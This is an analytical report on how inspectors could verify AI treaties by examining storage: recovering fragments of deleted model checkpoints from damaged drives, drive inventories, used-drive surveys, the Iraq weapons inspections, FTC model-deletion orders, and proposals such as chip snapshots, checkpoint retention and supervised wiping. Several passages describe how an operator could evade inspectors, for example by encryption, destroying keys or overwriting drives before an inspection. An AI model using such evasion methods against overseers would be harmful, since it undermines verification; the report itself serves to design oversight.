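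Inspectors could also sample the debris. Suppose an operator destroyed all 5,000 drives of the 100 PB cluster from the sampling example, and a 14 TB checkpoint had been spread evenly across them. Each 20 TB drive would have held 2.8 GB of the checkpoint and would break into about 11,000 particles. If each drive had written its share in one continuous run, about one particle in 100 would contain part of the checkpoint. Inspectors would need about 300 random particles for a 95% chance of picking at least one that did. Mixing the debris from all the drives would not change those odds, but adding debris from unrelated drives would lower them.

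### What laboratories have read from damaged drives

The calculation gives the amount of data present but does not show whether anyone can read it. No one appears to have published an experiment that recovered files from a bent, pierced or shredded platter or from a broken flash chip. Hatfield lists laboratory methods that a standard has to account for, including spin stands, electron microscopy and X-ray probing, but gives no results or speeds for them.

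| Damage to a hard drive | What may remain | How an examiner might read it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed circuit board | All the data | Fit another board, which Hatfield lists as a laboratory technique |
| Failed motor or heads, flat platters | All the data | Spin stand, demonstrated on a 3 GB drive from 1997 |
| Bent or pierced platters | Most of the magnetic film | No published demonstration |
| 2 mm particles | Up to 0.93 GB per side | No published demonstration |
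| Melted platters | Nothing | None |

A spin stand needs a flat, balanced platter because its head has to follow a track very close to the surface. A hole 10 mm wide would remove only about 1.5% of the recorded area on each side of a platter, but the damage around it could wreck the head.

Magnetic force microscopes can examine small particles, since the sample doesn't have to spin. Their main problem is that their resolution is too coarse to separate neighboring bits at the 12-nanometer size assumed here. Kanekal's method made many errors even on an intact platter with much larger bits.

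The only available estimate of scanning speed is Sobey's, at more than a year per platter. If that covers both sides, one side of a 2 mm particle would take at least three hours. Scanning both sides of 300 particles would take one microscope nearly three months. Several microscopes could share the work, so it would be practical for a government if the images were sharp enough. Speed alone therefore doesn't rule out identifying a model from debris. Reassembling a model would take too long, because scanning all the platters from 5,000 drives at the same rate would take tens of thousands of microscope-years.

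NSA says it conducts continuous research on data recovery, so it may know of better techniques.

Flash chips can hold even more data in a small area. If a chip stores 125 GB on 60 square millimeters, a fragment 2 mm square holds about 8 GB. However, a chip needs wiring to select a cell and measure its charge, and a crack can cut that wiring. An examiner would then have to measure the trapped charge some other way, in cells stacked more than a hundred layers deep.

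Recovery from a broken flash drive therefore depends mainly on whether any chips survived whole. A drive contains several, and a blow that snaps the circuit board may miss some of them. An examiner can remove an undamaged chip and read it as Wei and colleagues did. One such chip might yield tens of gigabytes of a checkpoint if the data was unencrypted and the drive had not already erased it. The NSA requires owners to disintegrate solid-state devices in an approved machine or burn them above 500 °C.

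### What destruction leaves behind

If laboratories can't read the debris from destroyed drives, the debris is only a sign that data was erased, and inspectors have to rely on other evidence that the drives existed.

The weight of the debris can help investigators check how many drives were destroyed. A large hard drive weighs about 0.7 kg, so 5,000 of them would leave roughly 3.5 tonnes of material, mostly metal. A recycling company may have weighed it on arrival. If 5,000 drives were reported destroyed but the contractor received only enough metal for 3,000, the total could reveal the discrepancy, though it would not identify a particular drive.

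Serial numbers may not survive on the debris. NSA's definition of sanitization includes removing labels, markings and activity logs, and NSA also tells staff in its manual to destroy devices in bulk where feasible and mix what remains. These precautions are sensible against spies, but they also prevent an inspector from linking a particle to a specific server.

Following NIST's guidance, by contrast, creates a written record. In the draft, a full certificate lists each drive's manufacturer, model, serial number and source, as well as the sanitization technique and tool used. It also names the people who checked the result and gives the date, the place and the drive's destination if known. The owner can also record whether the data had a backup and where it is. This optional entry could be the most valuable one for inspectors looking for a checkpoint, because it might lead them to an intact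 copy.

The draft allows organizations to skip certificates for large numbers of drives that hold data of very low confidentiality. An AI company could hardly describe its unreleased models that way. If it certified the destruction of its office computers' drives but kept no records for the drives that stored checkpoints, inspectors would have good reason to question the missing records.

Certificates are easy to forge, so records held by other companies are more useful. The supplier may know which serial numbers it delivered, the manufacturer may know which drives came back under warranty, and the shredding contractor may know which drives it received. An operator would have to alter or explain all of these records consistently.

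The cluster may also show when a drive was removed. Operators usually refill an empty slot quickly, and drives commonly record their hours of operation. A drive with 200 hours is probably a recent replacement if the drives around it have 20,000. An operator could hide the change by installing a used drive or, with more effort, by altering the counter.

### Missing drives with an innocent explanation

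Hatfield estimates that owners destroy tens of millions of drives every year. Many destroy drives they could verifiably wipe, because they worry about data leaks or face government rules on proof of destruction. Large cloud companies also destroy old drives by default, as the CHIPS Alliance noted, so a missing drive in a data center is normal.

The operator of a large cluster could have good reasons to destroy more than 1,000 drives a year. If a cluster has 5,000 drives and replaces them every five years, it retires an average of 1,000 a year. If another 1.5% fail each year, that adds about 75.

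The timing of drive failures may be more informative than the total. With 75 failures a year, the cluster would average about six a month. If drives failed independently, the chance of 20 or more failures in a given month would be about one in 100,000. But a manufacturing fault or a power surge can cause many failures at once, so a spike just before an inspection would justify questions but not a conclusion. Planned replacement also happens in large batches. An operator with an innocent reason should be able to produce purchase orders or a replacement schedule from before the inspection was announced.

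Some of this may change, because many organizations find destroying drives less acceptable than they once did, according to Chandramouli and colleagues. If operators purge and reuse most of their drives, missing ones will stand out more. Inspectors would not recover data from a properly purged drive, but they could at least check that it exists and has been purged.

### What a drive inventory could show

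An inventory helps distinguish routine destruction from a cover-up by accounting for every drive from purchase to disposal. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend in the draft that organizations record each drive at three points: when it enters the organization, when it leaves its last place of use, and when it reaches the sanitization site. If an organization tracks drives only at the last point, its records show that it sanitized those drives but not whether others went missing on the way.

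Here is how the accounts might look for a hypothetical cluster with 5,000 slots.

| Drives | Number | Evidence other than the operator's word |
|---|---|---|
| Bought since the cluster opened | 5,600 | Suppliers' invoices |
| Now in the servers | 5,000 | Inspectors' count |
| On the spares shelf | 120 | Inspectors' count |
| Returned under warranty | 30 | Manufacturer's records |
| Certified as destroyed | 430 | Contractor's records and weight of debris |
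| Unaccounted for | 20 | None |

The 430 destroyed drives are not suspicious in themselves if their dates and serial numbers match the other records. The 20 unexplained drives are a bigger problem because they could hold 400 TB, enough for 28 full checkpoints of the trillion-weight model. Careless bookkeeping might also explain the gap, since 20 errors in 5,600 entries is a rate of less than 0.4%.

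The main weakness of an inventory is that one missing drive could hold a complete copy of the weights. The 2 TB file would fit ten times on a 20 TB drive, so inspectors would have to account for every drive to rule out a hidden copy. Few organizations keep records that good over several years. An inventory is better at detecting the removal of hundreds of drives than the theft or concealment of one.

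Tracking drives by serial number would work best if inspectors recorded the numbers themselves before any dispute arose. On later visits, they could check which drives were missing and trace those serial numbers to a contractor or manufacturer. If they started only after suspecting a violation, they would depend on the operator's old records, and the operator could have bought some drives without recording them.

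Inspectors can learn more from the inventory by combining it with file-system records. Suppose those records show that a checkpoint was stored on 300 of the 5,000 drives, or 6%. If the operator destroyed 20 drives for unrelated reasons, only one or two would normally come from that group. If all 20 did, chance would be an implausible explanation, although there might be an innocent one, such as a faulty production batch. The comparison would not work for a checkpoint spread over every drive in the cluster, because any destroyed drive would have held part of it.

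Even a perfect drive inventory would not reveal that an operator had copied the weights to another site over a network, because every drive could still be in its slot with the right serial number.

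## Surveys of discarded drives and past investigations

People trying to erase data may miss a drive, use the wrong command or forget a backup. Laboratory tests cannot show how often this happens, but surveys of second-hand drives give a rough idea for ordinary owners. Past investigations, above all the long search for Iraq's weapons, show where evidence turned up after people had tried to get rid of it.

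### What sellers leave on used drives

Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat carried out the best-known early survey as graduate students at MIT and published it in 2003. They bought 158 used drives from eBay and other sources for less than $1,000. According to MIT News, the previous owners had properly sanitized only 12 of them. The drives held more than 5,000 credit card numbers, as well as medical records, company finances and gigabytes of personal email.

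Garfinkel (2006) later pointed out that the two students did not determine why the owners had left the data behind. Other surveys suggest that many sellers mistook deletion or formatting for erasure. Comparitech reports that sellers had formatted 37% of the disks bought in Britain in 2018 and 14% of those bought in the United States. American sellers more often just deleted their files, and some sellers in both countries had not tried to remove anything. Recycling Today describes an earlier survey in which 11% of the drives with leftover data had undergone only a basic deletion.

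Companies with a commercial interest in the results ran several of the other surveys. Blancco, which makes erasure software, ran the one in Fortune's *People Leave a Scary Amount of Data on Hard Drives Before Selling* (2016) and took part in another, described in Paben's *Study finds sensitive data remains on used drives* (2019). A data-recovery company ran two more, covered in TechRadar's *Millions of deleted files recovered in hard drives purchased online* and Secure Data Recovery's *Hidden Danger of Unsanitized Hard Drives*. ITPro's *Sensitive data lurking on discarded hard drives* covers research by the University of Glamorgan for the telecoms company BT.

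| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MIT News | 158 drives | 12 properly sanitized (8%) |
| ITPro | Over 300 hard disks | Sensitive data on more than a third |
| Fortune | 200 hard drives and flash drives | Leftover data on 78% |
| Comparitech | Disks bought in 2018 | Easily recoverable data on 54% (US) and 63% (UK) |
| Paben | Drives bought on eBay | Personal data on 15%, despite some attempt at wiping |
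| TechRadar | 100 hard drives | Files recovered from 35; 34 sanitized, 30 damaged, 1 encrypted |
| Secure Data Recovery | About 114 hard drives | Files recovered from 42; 31% sanitized, 37 drives damaged or encrypted |

The buyers counted different things, so the percentages are hard to compare, and they show no clear trend. Sellers had properly wiped about a third of the drives in the last two rows, a much larger share than in the MIT survey, but Comparitech reports that leftover data became more common between 2007 and 2018. Most of the samples consisted of hard drives, so they are little help in predicting what would remain on flash drives that use TRIM.

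Careless sellers are a poor guide to how a state would behave if it expected inspectors. The sellers have no reason to think anyone will examine their drives, and only one in 100 in the TechRadar survey had used encryption. A government could encrypt every checkpoint from the start, then have its staff purge the drives and send the drives to be shredded. The surveys also leave out the most careful owners, because shredded drives are not sold on eBay.

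The number of drives makes a government's task harder, though. A household has one or two to wipe, while the operator of a large cluster might have 5,000. If its staff failed to wipe 1% of them properly, 50 drives would still be readable. If an unencrypted 14 TB checkpoint had been spread evenly over the cluster, those 50 would hold 140 GB of it, which is far too little to run the model but more than enough to identify it.

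Even then, the operator might argue that the data came from somebody else. In *Poor Sanitization Practices and Questionable Digital Evidence*, Schneider, Fukami and colleagues (2025) examined 1,211 cheap USB drives sold as new and recovered previous users' data from recycled flash chips in 76 of them (6%). They found no recycled chips in 435 more expensive drives, so the argument is weak for an operator who buys new drives from a major manufacturer. It would be more plausible for a single fragment on a refurbished drive than for fragments of the same model on hundreds of drives.

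### Deleted records in criminal and political cases

Investigators sometimes recover the deleted file itself. In 2005 a serial killer known as BTK sent a floppy disk to a television station in Wichita, Kansas, which handed it to the police. An examiner found a deleted Word document whose properties included the name of a local church and a user called Dennis. These details, which the software had added without the killer noticing, soon led the police to arrest Dennis Rader, the president of the church council, who pleaded guilty to ten murders. The settings and step counts in a checkpoint could expose an operator in the same way.

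In other cases the evidence came from a second copy. During the Iran-Contra affair of 1986, the White House aide Oliver North deleted emails and shredded papers about secret arms sales, but investigators recovered the emails from the computer system's backup tapes. UN weapons inspectors later talked of the "Oliver North problem" when they suspected that destroyed papers survived on a computer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Hiding Arms Data on Computers Made in America*.

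A second copy may preserve only part of the record. The US Department of Defense searched for missing logs from the 1991 Gulf War on nuclear, biological and chemical warfare. Its investigators concluded that staff had most probably destroyed both the paper and disk versions in 1994 or later, in connection with an office move. They recovered about 15 pages of new entries because someone had copied extracts into a separate document.

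Brazilian federal police seized encrypted hard drives from the Rio de Janeiro apartment of the banker Daniel Dantas in 2008. Brazilian examiners spent five months trying to guess the passwords, and the FBI then tried for about a year before returning the drives in 2010, still locked. Nobody had wiped or damaged the drives, and they were in police possession the whole time.

*Digital Forensics Under Pressure* (Park, 2025) describes an American fraud case in which FBI agents searching Ramona Fricosu's home in Colorado found a laptop with full-disk encryption. It was running, logged in and deleting files, while its flash drive used TRIM to clear the deleted data. Cutting the power would have stopped the deletion but locked the drive. A judge later ordered Fricosu to hand over a decrypted copy, but investigators unlocked the laptop in 2012, before she had done so. Her lawyer said they had probably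 used a password from her co-defendant. Several administrators may know how to unlock a cluster's storage, and inspectors would need help from only one of them.

### Iraq's secret destruction of its weapons

The largest attempt to reconstruct destroyed evidence followed the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 km, and to destroy them under international supervision. A new Special Commission, UNSCOM, checked this, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear program. Iraq declared only part of what it had. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) reproduces an UNSCOM briefing that lists 48 operational missiles that Iraq declared, and 85 that it kept along with all its biological weapons.

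In June 1991, IAEA inspectors photographed nuclear equipment that Iraq had hidden. Iraq then secretly destroyed many of its hidden weapons. It blew up missiles and warheads, buried the remains in the desert and melted down other items, but did not admit any of this until March 1992. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) quotes Iraq's explanation that the destruction was "entirely unrecorded" because nobody had expected to have to prove it.

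UNSCOM tried to work out a material balance, which follows the same logic as a drive inventory. The number of weapons Iraq had bought or built should equal the number it had used, destroyed or still possessed. This worked well for the imported missiles because the foreign supplier provided the engines' serial numbers. When inspectors dug up the debris in 1996 and 1997, they identified engine remains from 83 of the 85 missiles. They had less success with several other items.

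| What Iraq said it had destroyed in secret | Position in January 1999 |
|---|---|
| 85 imported missiles | Engine remains from 83 identified |
| 45 warheads for chemical or biological agents | 43 to 45 accounted for |
| 165 conventional warheads | No remains of about 50 |
| 7 missiles built in Iraq | No remains |
| Over 500 tonnes of missile propellant | No inventory or other proof |
| Over 1,000 R-400 aerial bombs | About 500 unaccounted for |

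Even UNSCOM's good results depended partly on information from Iraq. Iraq had imported 819 missiles, and UNSCOM relied largely on Iraqi documents to account for the 516 reportedly fired in the war with Iran. In July 1998, inspectors found a document at Iraqi air force headquarters indicating that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. If the figures were right, UNSCOM had started its accounting from the wrong total. Iraqi officials took the document away, but the inspectors had already noted some of its contents.

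Iraq also planted false debris. In April 1992 it showed inspectors what it said were the remains of 45 chemical warheads, and the inspectors counted 43 nose cones. Iraq later admitted that it had placed about 25 of the cones there to hide that some of the destroyed warheads were biological.

Aerial photographs exposed other false claims. Iraq said it had destroyed several missile launchers in July 1991, but pictures from that month showed no destruction at the site. It did not correct the date to October until August 1997, after UNSCOM had confronted it with the evidence. Inspectors could similarly compare an operator's account of when it deleted a checkpoint with dated records that the operator does not control, such as a cloud provider's logs.

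### Documents, purchases and computers

The biggest advance came after Hussein Kamel, who had been in charge of Iraq's weapons programs, defected in August 1995. Within weeks, Iraqi officials led inspectors to about 150 crates of documents on a chicken farm. IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) describes some 50,000 microfiche cards from the farm. Using these and other papers that Iraq handed over, the agency assembled an almost complete set of the nuclear program's 1,572 technical reports. In interviews, Iraqi officials denied that their intelligence service had worked on the nuclear program until inspectors showed them copies of their own papers, according to the IAEA (1997).

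The farm's papers on biological weapons were much less useful, and UNSCOM judged them of little significance. UNSCOM also learned from aerial photographs that someone had removed several shipping containers from the farm shortly before the inspectors arrived.

Inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological weapons program largely through the country's purchases. Iraq had cleaned its main biological weapons factory, Al Hakam, before their first visit in September 1991, and the samples they took there tested negative. In late 1994 UNSCOM discovered that Iraq had imported 39 tons of bacterial growth medium in 1988. Iraq claimed that the material was for medical tests and supplied documents it had "recreated", but in July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents. Similarly, an AI operator that had thoroughly cleaned its drives could still have to explain its large chip purchases.

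UNMOVIC, the inspectorate that replaced UNSCOM, warns in *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005) that negative samples "may easily lead to wrong conclusions", and it recommends taking samples early and keeping them until better methods are available. Its *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003) explains that anthrax DNA from two bombs dug up that year, twelve years after their destruction, matched the strain Iraq said it had used. This confirmed what those bombs had contained, but not how many others there had been. Inspectors in an AI case could likewise keep raw images of drives, because a fragment that matches nothing today might match a model that someone leaks or publishes later.

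Computer forensics played a smaller part, at least in what the inspectorates have published. UNSCOM reports that its teams regularly encountered "missing files, cleansed rooms, purged computers", but also that examining computers produced much useful information. In 1997 the Los Angeles Times described UN specialists recovering material that Iraqi staff had erased from hard drives after copying it to small disks. The disks were harder to find because Iraq could scatter them anywhere. Neither UNSCOM nor its successor seems to have published a list of the files it recovered.

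Inspectors sometimes saw evidence being destroyed and could not stop it. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that in September 1997 a team waiting for access to a site filmed people burning documents and dumping the ash in a river. The film was strong evidence of obstruction, but it did not show what the documents were about.

According to UNMOVIC, many members of the Security Council had expected the weapons inspections in Iraq to take about a year. They lasted from 1991 to 1998 and again from 2002 to 2003. When the inspectors left for the last time, they still did not know how much of the nerve agent VX Iraq had made or what had happened to all of it.

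### A wrong conclusion from missing hard drives

In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had replaced the hard drives of computers at some weapons facilities. Route Fifty's *Significa* (2003) quotes his conclusion: "There's only one answer to the why: to deceive, to hide".

After the invasion that March, the US-led Iraq Survey Group found more signs of erasure. David Kay, who led the search, reported in October that Iraqis had deliberately destroyed hard drives and burned particular files. In a storage room in one government basement, the group found burned computer frames, although the fire had not touched the adjacent rooms. The group also found equipment and research that Iraq had concealed from UN inspectors.

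However, it did not find the weapons that many governments had expected. Blix (2003) had already reported in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that UN inspectors had no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned programs. By January 2004, Kay believed that Iraq had got rid of the chemical and biological weapons it made before 1991 (Arms Control Association, *Kay Revives Fracas Over U.S. Intelligence on Iraq*).

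Powell may have been right that Iraq was hiding something, but the missing drives were poor evidence that it still had the weapons. A government might destroy computers to conceal earlier lies, illegal imports or the work of its security services. Inspectors would need the same caution if drives vanished from an AI cluster the week before an inspection.

### Orders to delete AI models

Regulators have ordered companies to delete AI models for privacy reasons. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app and had used customers' photos to develop face-recognition software. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed with biometric data from the app's users.

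The FTC accepted as proof a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that Everalbum had deleted them. The order did not specify a method of deletion or require an outside examiner to look at the drives. But Everalbum had to keep records showing its compliance and answer requests for further sworn reports within ten days, and FTC staff could interview any employee who agreed to talk.

In earlier privacy settlements, Google and Facebook paid $170 million and $5 billion but did not have to give up the algorithms they had developed with the data, according to the JOLT Digest. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* says the FTC took a tougher approach because a company that deletes only the data still benefits from it through the model. The FTC has since imposed similar terms on other companies, including the weight-loss company WW in 2022 and the pharmacy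 chain Rite Aid in 2023.

A sworn statement has some force within one country because an executive who lies in it risks prosecution, and a disgruntled employee can report the lie. Foreign inspectors could not prosecute a government for perjury, and government employees would take a much greater risk by talking to them. A copy could also still exist elsewhere, as it could after a key is destroyed.

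One clause of the FTC's order let Everalbum keep material that it needed to preserve as evidence or that another law required it to retain, but the company had to describe that material to the FTC under oath and later confirm its deletion. A similar clause would be useful in an international agreement, because inspectors investigating a forbidden model would want the operator to preserve the checkpoints until the investigation ended and then delete them.

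### Concealment that nobody discovered

The cases above show where evidence can survive but not how often it does, because successful deletions don't produce case reports. If a hundred organizations secretly erased incriminating data and investigators caught ten of them, the published cases would consist of ten recoveries, and a reader could easily get the impression that erasure seldom works. Nobody knows how many attempts succeed for each failure in the literature.

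Surveys of used drives largely avoid this problem because the buyers choose drives without knowing what is on them. Their weakness is that most of the people they sample had nothing to hide from an inspector. A lack of reports can also be misleading. In his slides, Garfinkel asks why the public so rarely heard about private data on second-hand computers, and he first considers the explanation that most owners disposed of their machines properly. The MIT survey had already contradicted that explanation.

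Iraq is a partial exception because the invasion gave outsiders access to buildings, archives and officials that UN inspectors had never had. Investigators could then check some of Iraq's claims about 1991, and they found that its claim to have destroyed the weapons was largely true. Inspectors enforcing an AI agreement should not count on getting that kind of access.

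## What AI verification proposals ask of storage

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements would have operators keep evidence about their training runs from the start, so inspectors would have less need to recover deleted files. This is meant to avoid the problem Iraq faced when it could not prove what it had secretly destroyed, because it had kept no records of the destruction.

### Snapshots and transcripts

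*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a system in which an AI chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model in its memory. The operator saves this snapshot on its own drives. The firmware also calculates a hash of the snapshot and stores it either in chip memory that only the firmware can write to or on a server that the inspectors trust. Because the timing is random, the operator can't swap in fake weights just beforehand.

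Shavit's worked example has each chip take a snapshot about once every ten days. A cluster of 10,000 chips would then produce about 1,000 snapshots a day. If each snapshot were 10 GB, the operator would have to store 10 TB a day, while their hashes would take up only about 32 KB.

Inspectors later read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the operator for the matching snapshots. They also ask for a transcript of the training run, which contains the settings, the training data in order and a series of checkpoints. To test the transcript, they rerun the training between a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints and check that the weights nearly match. They can't expect an exact match, because small hardware differences build up during training.

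An operator could delete a snapshot but not its hash, so the inspectors would still know that the chip had held something the operator could not produce. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt.

Shavit's proposed system doesn't depend on recovering anything from a drive. Shavit even suggests that operators could remove the storage from servers before sending them to a neutral inspection site.

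Shavit's proposal depends on chips with secure logging firmware, which many existing chips lack, and on a reliable way to detect fake transcripts. Shavit considers detection an unsolved problem because researchers have fooled earlier versions of the test. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also rates cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms that a treaty would need.

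### Retained records in other proposals

Later proposals also rely heavily on records that the operator keeps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did and inspectors check parts of it by rerunning the declared work. The operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run.

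In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of verification: security features in chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Some of the technical checks involve rerunning past computations, so the operator has to store training data or users' prompts. To reduce the risk of leaks, Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting this data, keeping only a random sample or storing it for a short time, perhaps days. Storing it for only days would be little help to inspectors who became suspicious months later.

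*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, proposes using network taps to record the traffic between machines. The operator stores the recordings, and the inspectors receive only signed hashes, which they can later use to check that random samples are genuine. Cankaya also suggests that parties give an independent body hashes of all their checkpoints.

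*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, favors special verification hardware in data centers and a separate data center that both sides have checked. According to the report, compliance with rules on data center computations cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

None of these proposals uses the recovery of deleted weights as a main mechanism. Wasil and colleagues list ten verification methods, including inspections that examine chip logs and training records, but drive forensics is not one of them. Neither their paper nor Shavit's analyzes what inspectors could learn from a drive after an operator has deleted the records.

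### A draft treaty with rules for chips but not drives

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of an agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². By the earlier estimate, Kimi K2's training used about three times the 10²⁴ limit.

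For monitored runs, a party would have to provide checkpoints, including the final model, on request. But the articles on training and inspections don't specify how long the operator has to keep them. If the operator's software deleted a checkpoint on schedule before anyone requested it, the parties could reasonably disagree about whether that was a breach.

The draft is much stricter about AI chips. A broken or surplus chip would still count as working until the treaty's technical body certified its destruction, and nobody could destroy chips without oversight. The same articles have no equivalent rule for drives.

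That omission matters most in a challenge inspection. Under the draft, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the call. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. These searches might catch someone carrying out a drive, but 24 hours is long enough to overwrite every 20 TB drive in the building, and destroying an encryption key takes less than a second.

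### Three rules a treaty could adopt

A treaty could let inspectors search for remnants, require operators to retain checkpoints and drives, or allow wiping only under supervision.

| Rule | What it can detect | Main cost | Innocent causes of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for remnants | An undeclared model, if its data is readable | Interrupted work and specialist equipment | Deleted files from permitted runs, downloaded models |
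| Retain checkpoints and drives | Missing records of a run that inspectors know about | Storage space and secure shelves | Corrupted files, faulty deletion software, lost drives |
| Supervise wiping | Drives that the operator wiped or removed on its own | Regular visits and slower reuse of drives | Drives that fail before their scheduled wipe |

Searching for remnants can reveal a run that the operator never declared, and it doesn't require the operator to have kept good records. But encryption can make the search useless, and finding no remnants proves little.

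A search would also raise many false alarms. The draft would let anyone train a model with fewer than 10²² operations without reporting it, so a data center could contain fragments of hundreds of legal models that match no public model. The inspectors would have to ask the operator how much computing each model had used.

### Making absence a breach

Under a retention rule, a missing checkpoint would itself be a breach, so inspectors would not have to work out what it had contained. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that an agreement could define a state's refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a procedural violation, even if nobody had shown that the state broke the main rules.

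The main weakness of retention is that inspectors have to know a checkpoint should exist. If an operator hides an entire training run, the operator's records will have no obvious gap. Retention therefore works best with a separate list of runs that the operator can't edit, such as the hashes from Shavit's chips or Cankaya's network taps.

A treaty would also have to specify which checkpoints to keep. If the trillion-weight model followed K2-Horizon's schedule, the software would save about 1,800 checkpoints of 14 TB each and keep about 90. Baker and colleagues use a 2024 price of $90 for a 2 TB consumer flash drive. At that price, drives for all 1,800 checkpoints would cost about $1.1 million, and drives for the 90 that are kept about $57,000.

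Server drives, spare copies and electricity would add to this, but storage would probably still cost far less than the chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips at about $500,000, so 1,000 chips would cost around $31 million.

Keeping fewer checkpoints means that each check requires more computing. In a run of 450,000 steps, rerunning the training between two consecutive checkpoints would take about 1.1% of the whole run's computing if one were kept every 5,000 steps, compared with about 0.06% if one were kept every 250. A sensible compromise might be to keep every checkpoint until the first inspection and only milestone checkpoints after that.

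Ordinary drive failures should cause few false alarms, because large storage systems can rebuild a failed drive's contents from redundant data. Small read errors are harder to deal with. Manufacturers of server hard drives commonly quote a rate of one unreadable sector per 10¹⁵ bits read. A 14 TB checkpoint contains about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bits, so without spare copies, roughly one in nine full reads would hit a bad sector.

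The parties could hash each 4 KB block separately, so that a bad sector would spoil only one hash out of 3.4 billion instead of the hash of a whole file. Nobody would then mistake such an error for a missing checkpoint.

A faulty cleanup program is harder to excuse because it could delete months of checkpoints at once, which would look exactly like a cover-up. Requiring a second, encrypted copy in another building would make such accidents much rarer and the excuse less believable. The operator could keep the key, so the copy could be opened only if both sides agreed.

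Cankaya warns that if a cheater can plausibly blame every mismatch on a malfunction, the threat of detection will no longer deter cheating. But if inspectors treat every bug as deliberate, the agreement will soon collapse. The parties would therefore need to test the system for common errors beforehand and agree on how to investigate them. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then conducting a focused investigation. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its AI clusters until the question was settled.

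Retention can also conflict with other duties. Baker and colleagues note that storing sensitive data may be in tension with data protection rules, and some AI companies promise certain customers not to retain their data. A treaty could reduce the conflict by requiring companies to keep checkpoints and training records but not customers' conversations.

### Wiping under supervision

Inspectors could not supervise every deletion in a working cluster, because training software deletes old checkpoints almost as fast as it saves new ones. Supervision is more practical for whole drives about to leave service.

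The operator of the 5,000-drive cluster in the earlier example would retire about 1,075 drives a year, or 90 a month, and could keep them on a locked shelf until a monthly inspection. Inspectors would check the serial numbers against their inventory, read a small sample of data from some of the drives, and watch the operator wipe the drives. They could then release the drives for reuse or sale, which would recover some of the cost of the visit.

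About six of the 90 drives would have failed, and some of those could not carry out a wipe command, so the inspectors would have to watch the operator destroy them. A failed drive still on the shelf would cause no alarm, but a missing one would need an explanation.

The rule would not reveal whether someone had copied the weights before the wipe. Shavit acknowledges that once a forbidden model exists, people can copy its weights without being detected. A treaty should also forbid wiping during an open investigation, even under supervision.

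These rules would probably work best together. Operators would retain selected checkpoints and wipe retired drives only in front of inspectors. Inspectors would search for remnants only if something was missing or they had other grounds for suspicion, which would limit costs and false alarms.

### Proofs of secure erasure

A drive can report that a wipe succeeded when it failed, as one did in Wei and colleagues' tests, so watching the command finish doesn't prove that it worked. A proof of secure erasure doesn't rely on the drive's report. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik introduced the idea in 2010 for small embedded devices.

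The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, tells it to store everything, and then asks for randomly chosen pieces. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that had secretly kept an old file would not have enough room for all the new data. For example, a 20 TB drive that had kept a 2 TB model would be missing a tenth of the random data, and would have only about a 0.5% chance of answering all 50 of 50 random requests correctly.

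The device must also be cut off from other machines during the test. Otherwise it could store the random data elsewhere and fetch the answers when needed.

Reliable erasure helps inspectors when they need to confirm that a forbidden model is gone, although during most of an investigation it destroys evidence they want. It could also help show that a machine's working memory contains no hidden program. Cankaya lists memory wiping among additional defenses against evasion.

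The main assumption is that the inspectors know the device's total memory. On the flash drive in the earlier example, filling all 900 GB that the computer can address would leave 124 GB unaccounted for. In a cluster with 100 PB of addressable space, the same ratio would leave about 14 PB, enough for nearly 1,000 full checkpoints of the trillion-weight model. Ordinary firmware is not designed to keep a model there, but old fragments could remain by chance. Inspectors would need the manufacturer's help, or their own count of the flash chips, to determine the real capacity.

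Verifiers would also need to know about every other device that could hold the model, because even a perfect proof for 5,000 drives would not rule out a copy on another drive in a desk drawer.

### Protecting what else is on the drives

A state might accept verification in principle but still refuse to let foreigners copy its drives. A commercial model's weights are among its owner's most valuable secrets, and a copy of the drives would reveal them in full. Baker and colleagues point out that stored AI data can also include medical records or classified intelligence. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state may believe the openness needed to prove compliance would make it less secure.

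Several of the proposals restrict what inspectors can take away. Scher and colleagues' draft would bar inspectors from removing storage devices or data from a training facility with a monitored run. Cankaya would not let confidential data leave the site, even encrypted. Under either restriction, inspectors could not send a flash drive to their own laboratory for chip-level reading.

One answer is a laboratory that both sides trust, located on the host's territory. Shavit proposes a similar setup for checking transcripts, in which the operator supplies the real data to a cluster with no outside connections and the inspectors see only the result. Baker and colleagues say the output could be as little as a yes or no. Even a few kilobytes could leak a valuable algorithm, although copying a large model would take terabytes.

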